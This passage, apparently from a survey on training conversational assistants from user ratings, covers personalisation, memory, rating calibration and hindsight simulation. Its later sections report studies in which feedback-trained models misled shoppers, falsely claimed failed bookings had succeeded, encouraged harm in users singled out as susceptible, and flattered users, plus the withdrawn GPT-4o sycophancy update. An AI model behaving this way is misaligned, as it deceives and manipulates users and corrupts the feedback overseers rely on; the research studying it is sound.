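Position is harder to separate from importance. In one of Wang and colleagues' tutoring examples, ITPO ranked the first reply highest from about the 20th training step on. That ranking may be right, because the simulated students were told to be vague at the start, so the first reply often had to find out what the problem was. But a model could produce the same ranking by learning that first replies are important, whatever they contain. Agreement with experts wouldn't reveal this if the experts also tended to choose first replies.

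Comparing the same turn across conversations removes some effects of position but introduces another error. Turn 3 may correct a mistake in one conversation and be a first draft in another, and the correction may look worse only because of the mistake before it. The FACA paper acknowledges that its comparisons become less appropriate as conversations diverge.

A developer could check a division by simulating what follows a few of the most heavily credited replies and their alternatives, as CollabLLM does. If a credited reply does no better than its alternatives, it probably didn't deserve the credit. Wang and colleagues note that estimating the value of every step through repeated simulation takes 8 to 10 times as many samples, which a learned division is meant to avoid. Checking a few dozen replies would take far fewer samples, and would show whether the credit went to the replies that mattered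 or just to the long ones.

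## Fitting the assistant to one person

The training methods above mostly produce one assistant for everyone. They treat the nurse's rating of 7 as if any user might have given it, although it partly reflects her own taste and rating habits. To fit the assistant to her, a developer has to learn her latent preferences, the things she wants that the assistant can't observe directly.

### What an average can hide

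Suppose a developer changes the assistant so that it asks a question before every draft. Four out of five users rate their conversations one point higher, and the fifth rates them two points lower. The mean rises by 0.4, so training on everyone's scores together favours the change, even though it makes every conversation worse for the fifth user. If the assistant asked only the users who like being asked, the mean would rise by 0.8 and no one's ratings would fall.

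Users do seem to differ this much. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model summarise users' preferences from their past conversations in WildChat. In a sample of 5,000 users, 50% preferred long, informative replies and 36% preferred concise ones. Sixty percent preferred expert-level answers, and 24% wanted answers a beginner could follow. Larger majorities preferred a serious tone (85%) and a clear structure (77%). If these four preferences were independent, only about a fifth of users would have the more common preference in all four. The preferences are probably correlated, so the true share may be higher, but an assistant that always follows the more common preference will still disappoint many people.

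*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small pilot in which seven students talked to a language model acting as a health coach. The model could analyse their fitness data, search the web and send reminders. The students gave star ratings to 280 of its 350 replies and filled in questionnaires about their health literacy and self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability to cope).

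The researchers then estimated how the coach would have done if it had used a tool in every reply, or in none. They needed no new conversations for this, because they could reweight the recorded replies:

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the score of a recorded reply. The weight $w_k$ is the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would have made the same choice, divided by the estimated probability that the real coach would make it. If $\pi$ always uses a tool, replies without one get a weight of zero, and replies with one get the most weight where the coach seldom used a tool. Ozolcer and Bae used a related formula for satisfaction that also corrects for unrated replies.

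A combined score for satisfaction, tool success and engagement was 0.304 for always using a tool and 0.044 for never using one, so a developer who looked only at this average would always use tools. The table shows the estimated effect on each group of students, with satisfaction in standard deviations.

| Health literacy | Self-efficacy | Tool success and engagement | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
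| High | High | +0.575 | −0.107 |
| High | Low | +0.595 | +0.525 |
| Low | Low | +0.165 | −0.431 |
| Low | High | −0.315 | −1.436 |

Satisfaction fell in three of the four groups, and by a lot in one. The combined score could still rise because it gives tool success a weight of 0.5 for students with high health literacy and 0.2 for the rest. Average satisfaction was no better with tools (−0.654) than without (−0.623), so whether tools help on average depends on the weights chosen.

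The pilot is far too small to show which people dislike tools. Its seven students fell into four groups, an average of fewer than two per group, so the large loss may describe only one or two people. The 95% intervals for the two combined scores also overlap, and the students rated single replies, not whole conversations. Still, the student's identity explained only 1.6% of the variation in ratings. The students were about equally generous overall, so a developer who compared their average ratings would not have noticed that they wanted different things. This would matter if it held up in a larger study.

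### How slowly ratings reveal a taste

Suppose half of a tutoring assistant's users like lessons told as stories, and the assistant doesn't know whether a new user is one of them. A story-based lesson earns a good rating with probability 0.8 from someone who likes stories and 0.3 from someone who doesn't. If $b$ is the assistant's belief that the user likes stories, Bayes' rule gives the new belief after a good rating:

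$$b' = \frac{0.8\,b}{0.8\,b + 0.3\,(1-b)}$$

The table also includes the effect of asking the user directly, assuming that people answer correctly nine times out of ten.

| Evidence | Belief that the user likes stories |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| One good rating | 73% |
| Two good ratings | 88% |
| Three good ratings | 95% |
| Two good ratings and one bad | 67% |
| The user says yes when asked | 90% |
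| The user says yes, then gives one good rating | 96% |

A user who likes stories gives three good ratings in a row only 51% of the time, and a single bad rating outweighs a good one. For such a user, the belief takes about six rated lessons on average to reach 95%. At one rated conversation a week, that is a month and a half to learn a single yes-or-no preference. The assistant would also have to know both probabilities in advance.

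One direct answer is worth slightly more than two good ratings. It is also easier to tell which preference an answer refers to, whereas a user may rate a story-based lesson highly because the explanation was clear rather than because they like stories. But answering a question takes some patience, and people don't always know what they will like. Questions are also limited to differences that the developer or the assistant has thought of.

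If the assistant neither asks nor experiments, it may never learn a user's taste. Suppose it can also give a plain lesson, which earns a good rating from 60% of both kinds of user. For a new user, a story-based lesson has a 55% chance of a good rating, so an assistant that maximises the next rating always gives the plain one. Since both kinds of user rate the plain lesson alike, the assistant's belief that this user likes stories stays at 50%. If it knew each user's taste, it could give stories to the people who like them and raise the overall share of good ratings from 60% to 70%.

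### Rewarding what the assistant learns

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, address this by giving the assistant an extra reward whenever a turn improves its picture of the user. A user model reads the conversation so far and assigns a probability to every type of user. If $b_k(u)$ is the probability it gives to the user's true type $u$ after turn $k$, one way to write the curiosity reward is

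$$r_k^{\text{cur}} = b_k(u) - b_{k-1}(u).$$

For the new user of the tutoring assistant, the plain lesson gets no reward because it leaves the belief unchanged. A rated story-based lesson raises the probability of the true type from 0.50 to 0.63 on average, so its reward is 0.13. A direct question raises it to 0.82 on average, so its reward is 0.32. This average is below 0.90 because a wrong answer lowers the probability of the true type.

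The curiosity reward supplements the outcome score given at the end of the conversation. It requires no rating, so a useful question gets credit as soon as the user answers. But the developer has to know the user's true type during training, which is why Wan and colleagues used simulated users.

Adding up the rewards shows how they change the assistant's aim. With a weight $\lambda$, the total for a conversation is

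$$R(\tau) + \lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^{\text{cur}} = R(\tau) + \lambda\big(b_K(u) - b_0(u)\big),$$

because all the beliefs in between cancel out. The assistant is therefore paid for what it knows about the user at the end, whether or not it used that knowledge. Suppose outcome scores run from 0 to 1, a question costs 0.05 in patience, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. The question about stories earns $0.2 \times 0.32 = 0.064$, so the assistant should ask it even if the user only wants a typo corrected.

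A developer can prevent such needless probing by subtracting $\lambda\,b_K(u)$ at the end of the conversation. The total then differs from $R(\tau)$ only by a constant for each user, so the best policy is the same as without the curiosity reward. The assistant still receives credit for the question early, which can speed up training.

Wan and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. In one, the assistant played a health adviser that had to learn about a user over several turns, then recommend an exercise strategy. It received the outcome reward only if the strategy matched the user's hidden profile. A model trained on example conversations succeeded 54% of the time. Training on the outcome reward alone raised this to 68.5%, and adding the curiosity reward raised it further. The other task was Education Dialogue, the simulated lessons that Shani and colleagues used. In these lessons, the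 curiosity reward helped the teacher adapt to the student's learning style.

The exercise task suits the method unusually well because each user has one correct strategy, which the assistant can identify only by learning about them. The nurse's cover letter depends partly on her tastes, but also on many things unrelated to her personality.

Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, use a close relative of the curiosity reward. After every turn, their assistant writes down a profile $\hat P_k$ of the simulated user, and the reward measures its overlap with the true profile $P$:

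$$r_k^{\text{profile}} = \frac{2\,|\hat P_k \cap P|}{|\hat P_k| + |P|}$$

This rewards the quality of the profile at every turn rather than its improvement. A fact learned in turn 1 of a five-turn conversation is therefore rewarded five times, while one learned in turn 5 is rewarded once, so the assistant has a stronger incentive to ask early. A separate reward measures how well each reply fits the inferred profile.

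Before this training, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 8 out of 100 on a test of how well replies match a simulated user's profile. Training on fixed pairs of better and worse replies raised the score to 45, while using the new method instead raised it to 73. On profiles with unfamiliar kinds of information, the three scores were 2, 27 and 53. GPT-4o-mini played the users and judged the replies during training, so these results don't show whether real people would feel better understood.

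Ozolcer and Bae also tried a curiosity reward, in a simulation with four types of user. Theirs pays for any fall in the uncertainty of the belief, measured by its entropy $H$, and never goes below zero:

$$r_k = \max\{0,\; H(b_{k-1}) - H(b_k)\}$$

Rewarding the assistant for becoming more certain has two weaknesses. The assistant receives the reward even if it is wrong. It can also get more reward by becoming less certain and then certain again, because the formula ignores increases in uncertainty. Ozolcer and Bae limited these effects by applying the reward only in the first two turns and giving it a small weight.

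In their simulation, the reward raised the share of users who reached their goal from 93.5% to 97%. But the reported accuracy in identifying the user's type was only 4.5 to 7.5%, while guessing among four equally common types would give 25%. The assistant also chose actions that suited the user's type slightly less often than before. The improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than a better understanding of the user.

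### Remembering a user between conversations

An assistant that asks the same questions in every conversation soon becomes tiresome. In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether giving the assistant a memory can prevent this. They gave each of 100 simulated users three preferences for how an assistant should work with them, such as ending every reply with the key points. Each user then worked on 20 problems from each of five collections, one problem per conversation, and each conversation had at most ten turns.

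The simulated user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see. If a reply is helpful and respects the user's preferences, the user adds to the draft. If the reply violates a preference, the user leaves the draft unchanged and corrects the assistant. After each conversation, the assistant writes a reflection on what the user seems to want and updates its memory. It receives the memory at the start of the next conversation, and a language model also picks out relevant parts at every turn.

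Mehri and colleagues then trained two small models to write better reflections. A language model compared each reflection with the messages in which the user had corrected the assistant. A reflection earned a higher reward if it covered all these corrections without inventing anything, and a further reward if it followed the required format.

| Model | Problems solved | Corrections per conversation |
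|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 41.8% | 2.98 |
| With memory | 46.4% | 1.96 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 36.2% | 2.67 |
| With memory | 35.2% | 2.62 |
| With memory and training | 39.6% | 2.01 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.0% | 2.63 |
| With memory | 35.5% | 2.11 |
| With memory and training | 36.8% | 1.85 |

For the largest model, memory reduced corrections by about a third, and performance improved fastest in the first five conversations. Memory worked about as well as giving the assistant the user's true list of preferences. The researchers attribute this to the reflections, which also record when a preference applies and how to satisfy it. Memory didn't help Qwen until the model had learned to write good reflections.

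Part of the gain in solved problems comes from the study's design, because the simulated users refuse to use a reply that ignores their preferences. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real people can often use such a reply. The drop in corrections is more relevant to real use, but real users may express their preferences less clearly or not at all.

In one study, 19 people each completed three sessions with a standard assistant and three with one that had a memory. By the third session, conversations with the memory had a median of 6 turns for programming and 4 for mixed tasks, compared with 10 and 8 without it. Satisfaction rose over the sessions with the memory. Because participants had adopted a set of preferences for the study, the results are stronger evidence that the assistant can remember instructions than that it can discover someone's own taste. Participants said that the memory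 worked less well across different kinds of tasks, and that restating a preference worked better than relying on the memory.

Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, use a weaker signal to decide which memories matter. A small model turns the conversation into notes such as "when solving algebra, show each step". Each note $m$ has a vector $v_m$, a list of numbers that represents its content, and each user has a long-term vector $z_L$ and a short-term vector $z_S$. The score for retrieving a note is

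$$s(m) = s_0(m) + \big(\beta_L z_L + \beta_S z_S\big)\cdot v_m,$$

where $s_0(m)$ measures how relevant the note is to the current request, and the two $\beta$s set the influence of the vectors.

The user's next message then provides a reward between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower it, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" raise it. Both vectors move towards the notes the assistant just used if the reward is above this user's running average, and away from them if it is below. The short-term vector fades during a conversation and resets to zero for the next one, while the long-term vector carries over.

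Hao and colleagues tested this on 60 simulated users with 60 conversations each, in mathematics and programming.

| Method | Tasks completed | Ran out of turns | User's words, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Reflections after each conversation | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| Retrieved notes without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
| Retrieved notes with user vectors | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |

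The user vectors hardly changed how many tasks the assistant completed, but they saved users some effort. Users wrote about 7% less than with reflections, and fewer conversations ran out of turns. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only barely (p = 0.046).

It's much less clear that the vectors represent users' tastes. Pairs of users with more preferences in common had only slightly more similar long-term vectors, and the correlation of 0.040 was not significant. The long-term vectors were tiny, with an average length of 0.0033 after 60 conversations. If the notes' vectors have a length of about 1, as is common, a long-term vector of that average length changes a note's score by at most about 0.0033, which should rarely affect which notes the assistant retrieves. Unless the short-term vectors were much larger, it's hard to see how the vectors could have reduced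 the share of conversations that ran out of turns from 44% to 26%.

Jin and colleagues use the summary of a user's preferences in training. In one version, the model rewrites a reply to fit the user's next message and learns to prefer the rewrite. Many messages can be used this way, since 26.5% of user messages in WildChat revised an earlier request or gave feedback on the reply, while 1.25% expressed praise. In the other, the model writes 64 replies to the same request, and a reward model that has read the summary picks the best and the worst. The assistant also sees the summary, so it can learn to give different users different replies.

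None of these methods is fitted to a person's final judgements.

| Method | What it learns about the user from |
|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | The simulated user's true type, plus the outcome of the conversation |
| Zhao and colleagues | The simulated user's true profile |
| Mehri and colleagues | Explicit corrections |
| Hao and colleagues | Keywords in the next message |
| Jin and colleagues | Past conversations and requests to change a reply |

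Mehri and colleagues' assistant would get something to remember from the nurse's complaint about the missing paragraph, but not from her rating of 7. These methods therefore learn little about users who never complain. Stored profiles also create risks. Hao and colleagues mention privacy, and an assistant could use a profile to flatter the people most susceptible to flattery.

### Taste and rating habit

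A developer who does want to learn from ratings has to separate what a user likes from how they use the scale. The usual correction is to compare each score with the same user's other scores:

$$z = \frac{R_u(\tau) - \bar R_u}{s_u}$$

Here $\bar R_u$ is the user's average score and $s_u$ is the standard deviation of their scores. If the nurse's ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, her 7 becomes +1. If they average 8 with the same standard deviation, it becomes −1, and training should make those replies less likely rather than more.

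This correction assumes that a low average reflects strictness, but a user may also give low scores because the assistant serves them badly. Standardising sets every user's average to zero, which removes the evidence that some users are served worse than others. A developer should therefore use standardised scores to learn what each user prefers, and keep the original scores to check whether some users are consistently unhappy.

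*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (PersTurnBench) tests how well an LLM judge can account for both taste and habit. It covers 90 people who planned trips, meals, gifts or ways of learning a skill. To predict a user's ratings for one kind of task, the judge gets a memory based on the same user's ratings for the other kinds. The memory mainly describes how the user judges replies, giving the average and spread of their past scores, their thresholds for satisfactory and excellent replies, and a list of requirements.

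The benchmark then calibrates the judge's scores to the user's scale. One method shifts them all until their average matches the user's past average. The other keeps only their order. If the judge ranks $n$ replies from worst to best, starting at 0, the reply with rank $q$ gets the score

$$\tilde y = F_u^{-1}\!\left(\frac{q + 0.5}{n}\right),$$

where $F_u$ is the distribution of the user's past ratings. Suppose a generous user has given 10% 3s, 30% 4s and 60% 5s. Out of ten new replies, the worst gets a 3, the next three get a 4 and the other six get a 5.

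The calibration that Züfle and colleagues proposed did not change any judge's ranking. Here each user has a separate conversion, so the ranking of replies from different users can change, and the overall correlation with people's ratings can improve. The table shows results for 20 of the users. An agreement of 0 is what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. The score for finding dissatisfied turns combines how many of them the judge finds with how often it is right when it flags one.

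| Information for the judge | Agreement with users | Finding dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Memory | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Memory and shifted average | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Memory and matched distribution | 0.34 | 0.41 |

Most of the improvement comes from the memory, but the memory contains the user's past scores as well as their requirements, so this comparison doesn't fully separate what a user wants from how they tend to score. Calibration adds less. The judge with memory and matched distributions produced the correlation of 0.36 mentioned earlier, which means its scores explain only about 13% of the variation in the 90 users' ratings.

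A drawback of matching the distribution is that six of the ten new replies would get a 5 even if all ten were terrible. To avoid this when comparing new assistants, the benchmark converts their scores with a fixed reference for each user, so a worse assistant can still get a lower average.

PersTurnBench covers ratings of single replies, and the dispute over whether to rate turns or whole conversations applies here too. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) provides rare evidence from users' own ratings of whole conversations. Over four months, 40 people had 1,872 sessions with an AI diary companion and rated each one from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned each session one of seven kinds of memory. In the simplest, the assistant saw only a summary of earlier conversations. The others added some or all of the earlier messages, or a search through them.

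Sumida and colleagues standardised the ratings within each user. They excluded nine people whose ratings hardly varied and two whose messages looked like templates or AI-written text, which left 1,270 sessions from 29 people. The nine made up nearly a quarter of the original participants, and their ratings gave almost no information about which sessions they preferred. A method that learns only from final judgements could not adapt to these people, however long they used the assistant.

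The assistant's accuracy on existing tests of direct questions about the past rose from 19.7% with only the summary to 70.1% with all earlier messages. But average satisfaction with each of the larger memories differed from the summary-only condition by less than 0.06 standard deviations. With about 180 sessions per condition, the standard error of such a difference is roughly 0.1, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Every condition included the summary, so the result doesn't show that memory is useless.

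The assistant often had the information and didn't use it. In one session, a user mentioned relaxing to music that the assistant had recommended. The assistant could name the artists when asked, but its reply was a general wish for a peaceful moment. When it had access to all earlier messages, it answered 78.8% of questions about such moments correctly but mentioned only 7.9% of the same facts in its replies. Newer models handle these moments better. With only the summary, GPT-5.5 showed that it remembered the topic in 53% of them, compared with 24% for the GPT-4.1-mini model in the study.

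In 48 sessions, users referred to something from the past. They rated sessions where the assistant picked up the reference 0.56 standard deviations higher than sessions where it didn't (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.98). The assistant's accuracy on direct questions made no difference to ratings. The comparison wasn't randomized, so easier conversations may have led to both better replies and higher ratings. When the assistant brought up the past uninvited, there was no clear benefit, and in eight sessions where the timing was bad, ratings were about half a standard deviation below the user's average.

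### Borrowing from other users

A new user has no past ratings, and most users will never provide many. Earlier, it took 144 rated conversations to estimate what a clarifying question was worth to one person. The developer can get a better estimate sooner by combining the user's own data with the average for other users:

$$\hat v_u = \rho\,v_u^{\text{own}} + (1-\rho)\,\bar v, \qquad \rho = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + 9/N}$$

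Here $v_u^{\text{own}}$ is the estimate from the user's own $N$ conversations, $\bar v$ is the average for everyone, and $\omega$ is how much the true value varies between users. The term $9/N$ is the square of the standard error from the earlier example. If $\omega$ is half a point, the user's own data should get 25% of the weight after 12 conversations, 50% after 36 and 80% after 144. The assistant therefore treats a user with unusual tastes like the average user for a long time, but less so with every rating.

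Other methods look for patterns in how users differ. They assume that a few shared factors explain most people's judgements:

$$R_u(\tau) \approx a_u + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_{uj}\,\phi_j(\tau)$$

The developer learns the factors $\phi_j$ from everyone's ratings. They might represent brevity, warmth or the number of questions. For a new user, the developer then only has to estimate the weights $w_{uj}$ and the user's general strictness $a_u$ from that user's ratings. Three factors require only four numbers per user, even if the factors combine hundreds of features of the conversation. The story example is the simplest case, with a single difference between users. But if someone cares about something that hardly affected other people's ratings, no choice of weights can represent it.

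*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared several personalised reward models. It used 2,830 questions from different people, each with a list of what the person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the list and one that avoided it. Human annotators scored how well the answers met the person's wishes, giving about 4.9 out of 5 to those that followed the list and about 1.5 to those that avoided it. A reward model had to give the higher score to the answer that followed the list, so guessing would be right half the time.

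| Reward model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for all users | 59% | 58% | 61% |
| VPL: infers a hidden variable for each user | 58% | 67% | 67% |
| GPO: predicts choices from a few examples | 59% | 67% | 68% |
| SynthesizeMe: writes a description of the user | 60% | 58% | 62% |
| PAL: mixes a few typical users | 49% | 49% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, without information about the user | 72% | 76% | 76% |

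The top five rows all use the same 8-billion-parameter model. VPL and GPO were clearly better than the shared model in two of the three areas, while PAL, the method closest to the formula above, did no better than guessing. The test was hard for all of them because the dataset has only one question per person, and Ma and colleagues had to adapt methods designed to learn from several choices by the same user. PAL's failure therefore doesn't show that shared factors can't work.

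Gemini did best without any information about the person, which suggests that most people would share many of these wishes. The answers that avoided the list also scored somewhat lower for general quality (4.3 to 4.7, compared with 4.9 to 5.0), and a good general judge can use that difference. For now, a stronger general model may be more useful to a developer than a weak personalised one. But a general model gives an answer the same score for every user, so it can't help when two users want opposite things.

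### Preferences that change

All these estimates get out of date if the user's tastes change. Suppose the tutoring assistant is 95% sure that a user likes stories, and the user's preference has a 5% chance of switching before each lesson. After ten lessons without ratings, the assistant should be only 66% sure. If it still acts as though it were 95% sure, it has no reason to check whether the user still likes stories.

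Giving older ratings less weight keeps the estimates current but makes them less precise. If each conversation gets 10% less weight than the one after it, the average is only as precise as an ordinary average of 19 conversations, however many the user has rated. In the clarifying-question example, the standard error would never fall below about 0.7 points. That is larger than the half-point effect the developer wants to measure, so ratings alone aren't enough to track a preference that is both weak and changeable.

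Hao and colleagues compromise by using two vectors, a short-term one for what the user wants today and a long-term one for what stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' assistant instead revises its profile after every turn. Neither experiment shows how well an assistant would follow a real person's tastes over months. The simulated users in *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB* keep the same preferences throughout, and Mehri and colleagues leave changing preferences to future work.

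A user's preferences can seem to change when they actually depend on the task. Jin and colleagues found users who wanted step-by-step reasoning in mathematics but quick answers to everyday questions. An assistant that forgets old evidence would keep relearning both preferences as the user switched between tasks. Notes that record when a preference applies, like the one about algebra, can keep both. When a reaction contradicts such a note, the assistant can't tell whether the user has changed their mind or the note was too general. Asking a short question would usually settle this faster than collecting several more ratings.

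## When the rating comes before the consequences

The methods described so far try to raise the score a user gives at the end of a conversation. For some tasks, the end of the conversation is too early to judge the result, even if the developer knows the user's taste exactly. When the nurse gave her 7, the hospital hadn't read her letter yet, so her rating was partly a forecast of how well the letter would do. The assistant could have raised that forecast by writing a better letter, or just by telling her that recruiters love letters like this one.

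### Rating a forecast

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the problem with two expectations. Let $U$ be what the advice turns out to be worth to the user. At the end of the conversation, the user can only judge the foresight value $\overrightarrow V$, which is the $U$ they expect given what they now believe. The hindsight value $\overleftarrow V$ is the $U$ that a model of the world predicts without having read the assistant's claims. The rating then has two parts:

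$$\overrightarrow V = \overleftarrow V + \big(\overrightarrow V - \overleftarrow V\big)$$

The part in brackets is excess optimism, and training on the rating rewards it as much as real value. Suppose the nurse cares only about getting an interview, which is worth 10 points to her, and her draft has a 30% chance of earning one. Three more rounds of revision would raise the chance to 40%, which adds one point. A single sentence telling her that the draft is outstanding might raise her estimate from 30% to 60%, which adds three points to her rating. It could also harm her, because a confident applicant may not apply elsewhere.

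### Showing the outcome first

Liang and colleagues' remedy is to let the evaluator see what happened before judging. Since waiting for real consequences is slow and exposing people to bad ones raises ethical problems, they simulate the consequences. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), and their main test is a shop:

1. A simulated customer needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asks the shop's chatbot about three options. The chatbot can see a table of features that the customer can't.
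2. The customer buys one of the products or leaves.
3. A language model acting as a world model works out the consequence, such as whether the television really has 8K resolution.
4. An evaluator compares two such visits, knowing the consequences, and picks the better service.
5. The chatbot trains on these choices in the usual way.

The version with immediate feedback skips step 3. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, played the evaluator and the world model, and each task had 10,000 comparisons for training. The researchers measured what the customer really got by

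$$U = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the customer buys nothing}\\ -1 & \text{if the product lacks the required feature}\\ \dfrac{\text{lowest suitable price}}{\text{price paid}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Trained with PPO on immediate feedback, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while $U$ fell to −0.71. At least 71% of its customers must therefore have bought something that didn't meet their requirement, and would have been better off leaving the shop. When the feedback was instead given with hindsight about the product they had bought, $U$ ended at 0.18.

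Liang and colleagues then ran the experiment with 200 people. Half used a version of Llama 3 trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained with hindsight. Each participant received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return the product.

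| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| True utility $U$ | −0.16 | 0.43 |

A developer who compared the two chatbots by their ratings at the end of the conversation would have seen no clear difference, since the gap of 0.05 is well below its standard error of about 0.14. In the ratings given after the outcome, the gap was more than one point in the other direction. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings were not significantly correlated with $U$.

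Hindsight was unusually easy in this study because the researchers could reveal within minutes whether a product had the feature, whereas the nurse might never learn why the hospital turned her down. The participants also spent no money of their own. So the study is good evidence that ratings can completely fail to reflect false claims, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary assistants.

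### How good the simulation has to be

The simulated consequences don't have to be perfect. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the user, so the assistant gains nothing by misleading anyone. When they used the small chatbot's own model to simulate the consequences, $U$ was 0.12 instead of 0.18, still far better than −0.71.

To see why, suppose each outcome is either good or bad, and the simulator predicts it correctly with probability $q$ whatever the advice was. The simulated difference between two pieces of advice is then $2q-1$ times the real one. At $q = 0.75$, the difference is half as large, so the developer needs about four times as many comparisons to detect it, but the better advice still scores higher on average. At $q = 0.5$, the simulated difference is zero, so the developer can't use it to tell which advice is better.

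Errors that depend on the advice are much worse. If a boastful letter gets an interview 30% of the time and a modest one 40%, but the simulator predicts that boasting works 60% of the time, training will produce boastful letters, even if the assistant never deceives the nurse. In the shop, the world model could look up the answer in a product table, but no such table exists for recruiters. The close agreement between simulated and human judgements in the study is therefore only mildly reassuring. The simulated evaluator chose the same shop as most people in all ten scenarios tested, but that result is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%.

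The evaluator may also see too little of what happened. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentions only the more expensive one. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and has no reason to complain. Only someone who knew about the cheaper dishwasher could tell that $U$ is 0.81 rather than 1. The researchers also tested full hindsight, which reveals such alternatives, but real users seldom have that information.

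Hindsight can stop too soon as well. If a user values each later step $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, and rewards per step lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, then looking $N$ steps ahead gives the difference between two policies to within

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the discounted reward that comes after the rating is at most 3.1 if the user rates after ten steps and 0.05 if they rate after fifty. A developer who asks a user about a career change after a week may learn very little about whether it was a good idea.

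### Learning whom to please

In an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which already had safety training. The conversations lasted only one or two turns.

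| Task | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| Talking to a user who wants to do something harmful | To encourage violence, theft or drug use |
| Booking a ticket when the booking tool fails | To say that the booking had succeeded |
| Advising a user who is unsure about a harmful choice | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Answering political questions | To agree with the user, however extreme their views |

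In the third task, the simulated user acted on the advice, had a good experience and rated the assistant's later replies more highly. The user gave these ratings after seeing only an early consequence of the advice. The researchers call this set-up unrealistic, though harmful things, such as smoking, can also be pleasant at first.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the first task susceptible. The model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged them to harm themselves or others, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. An invented example shows why so small a group was enough. Suppose harmful encouragement raises the chance of a thumbs-up from 30% to 90% with susceptible users and lowers it from 80% to 20% with the rest. Encouraging everyone would cut the average approval rate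 by about 58 percentage points, but encouraging only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 1.2 points without worsening anyone else's ratings. An assistant that infers its users' traits to serve them better could use the same inferences to single out susceptible users.

The remedies worked poorly. Mixing in safety examples barely reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. It did improve the models' scores on standard safety tests, but those tests had hardly detected the problem before. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some tasks, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk customers out of travelling, which is harder to notice.

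These were small models from 2024, and no real person took part. Later work suggests that feedback may not be the only source of flattery. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews a dispute over whether models are already sycophantic, meaning too ready to please and agree, before training on preferences. One team found that they were, but the result did not hold for OpenAI's models. The paper also cites a study of 11 models which found that preference datasets reward this behaviour. In 48% of the moral conflicts in that study, the models took whichever side the user took.

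### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025 partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company considers such ratings useful in general, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

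The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and its account describes no experiment that tested the changes separately, so we don't know how much of the flattery the thumbs data caused.

According to the account, nobody stopped the update because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the favourable reactions of users who had tried the model, even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, April 25, saw by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and began to withdraw it on Monday. The trial with users relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind of signal used in training. Such a trial can't catch a model that has learned to win approval in the wrong way, because the same behaviour will earn it good ratings in the trial.

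OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

### What people approve of

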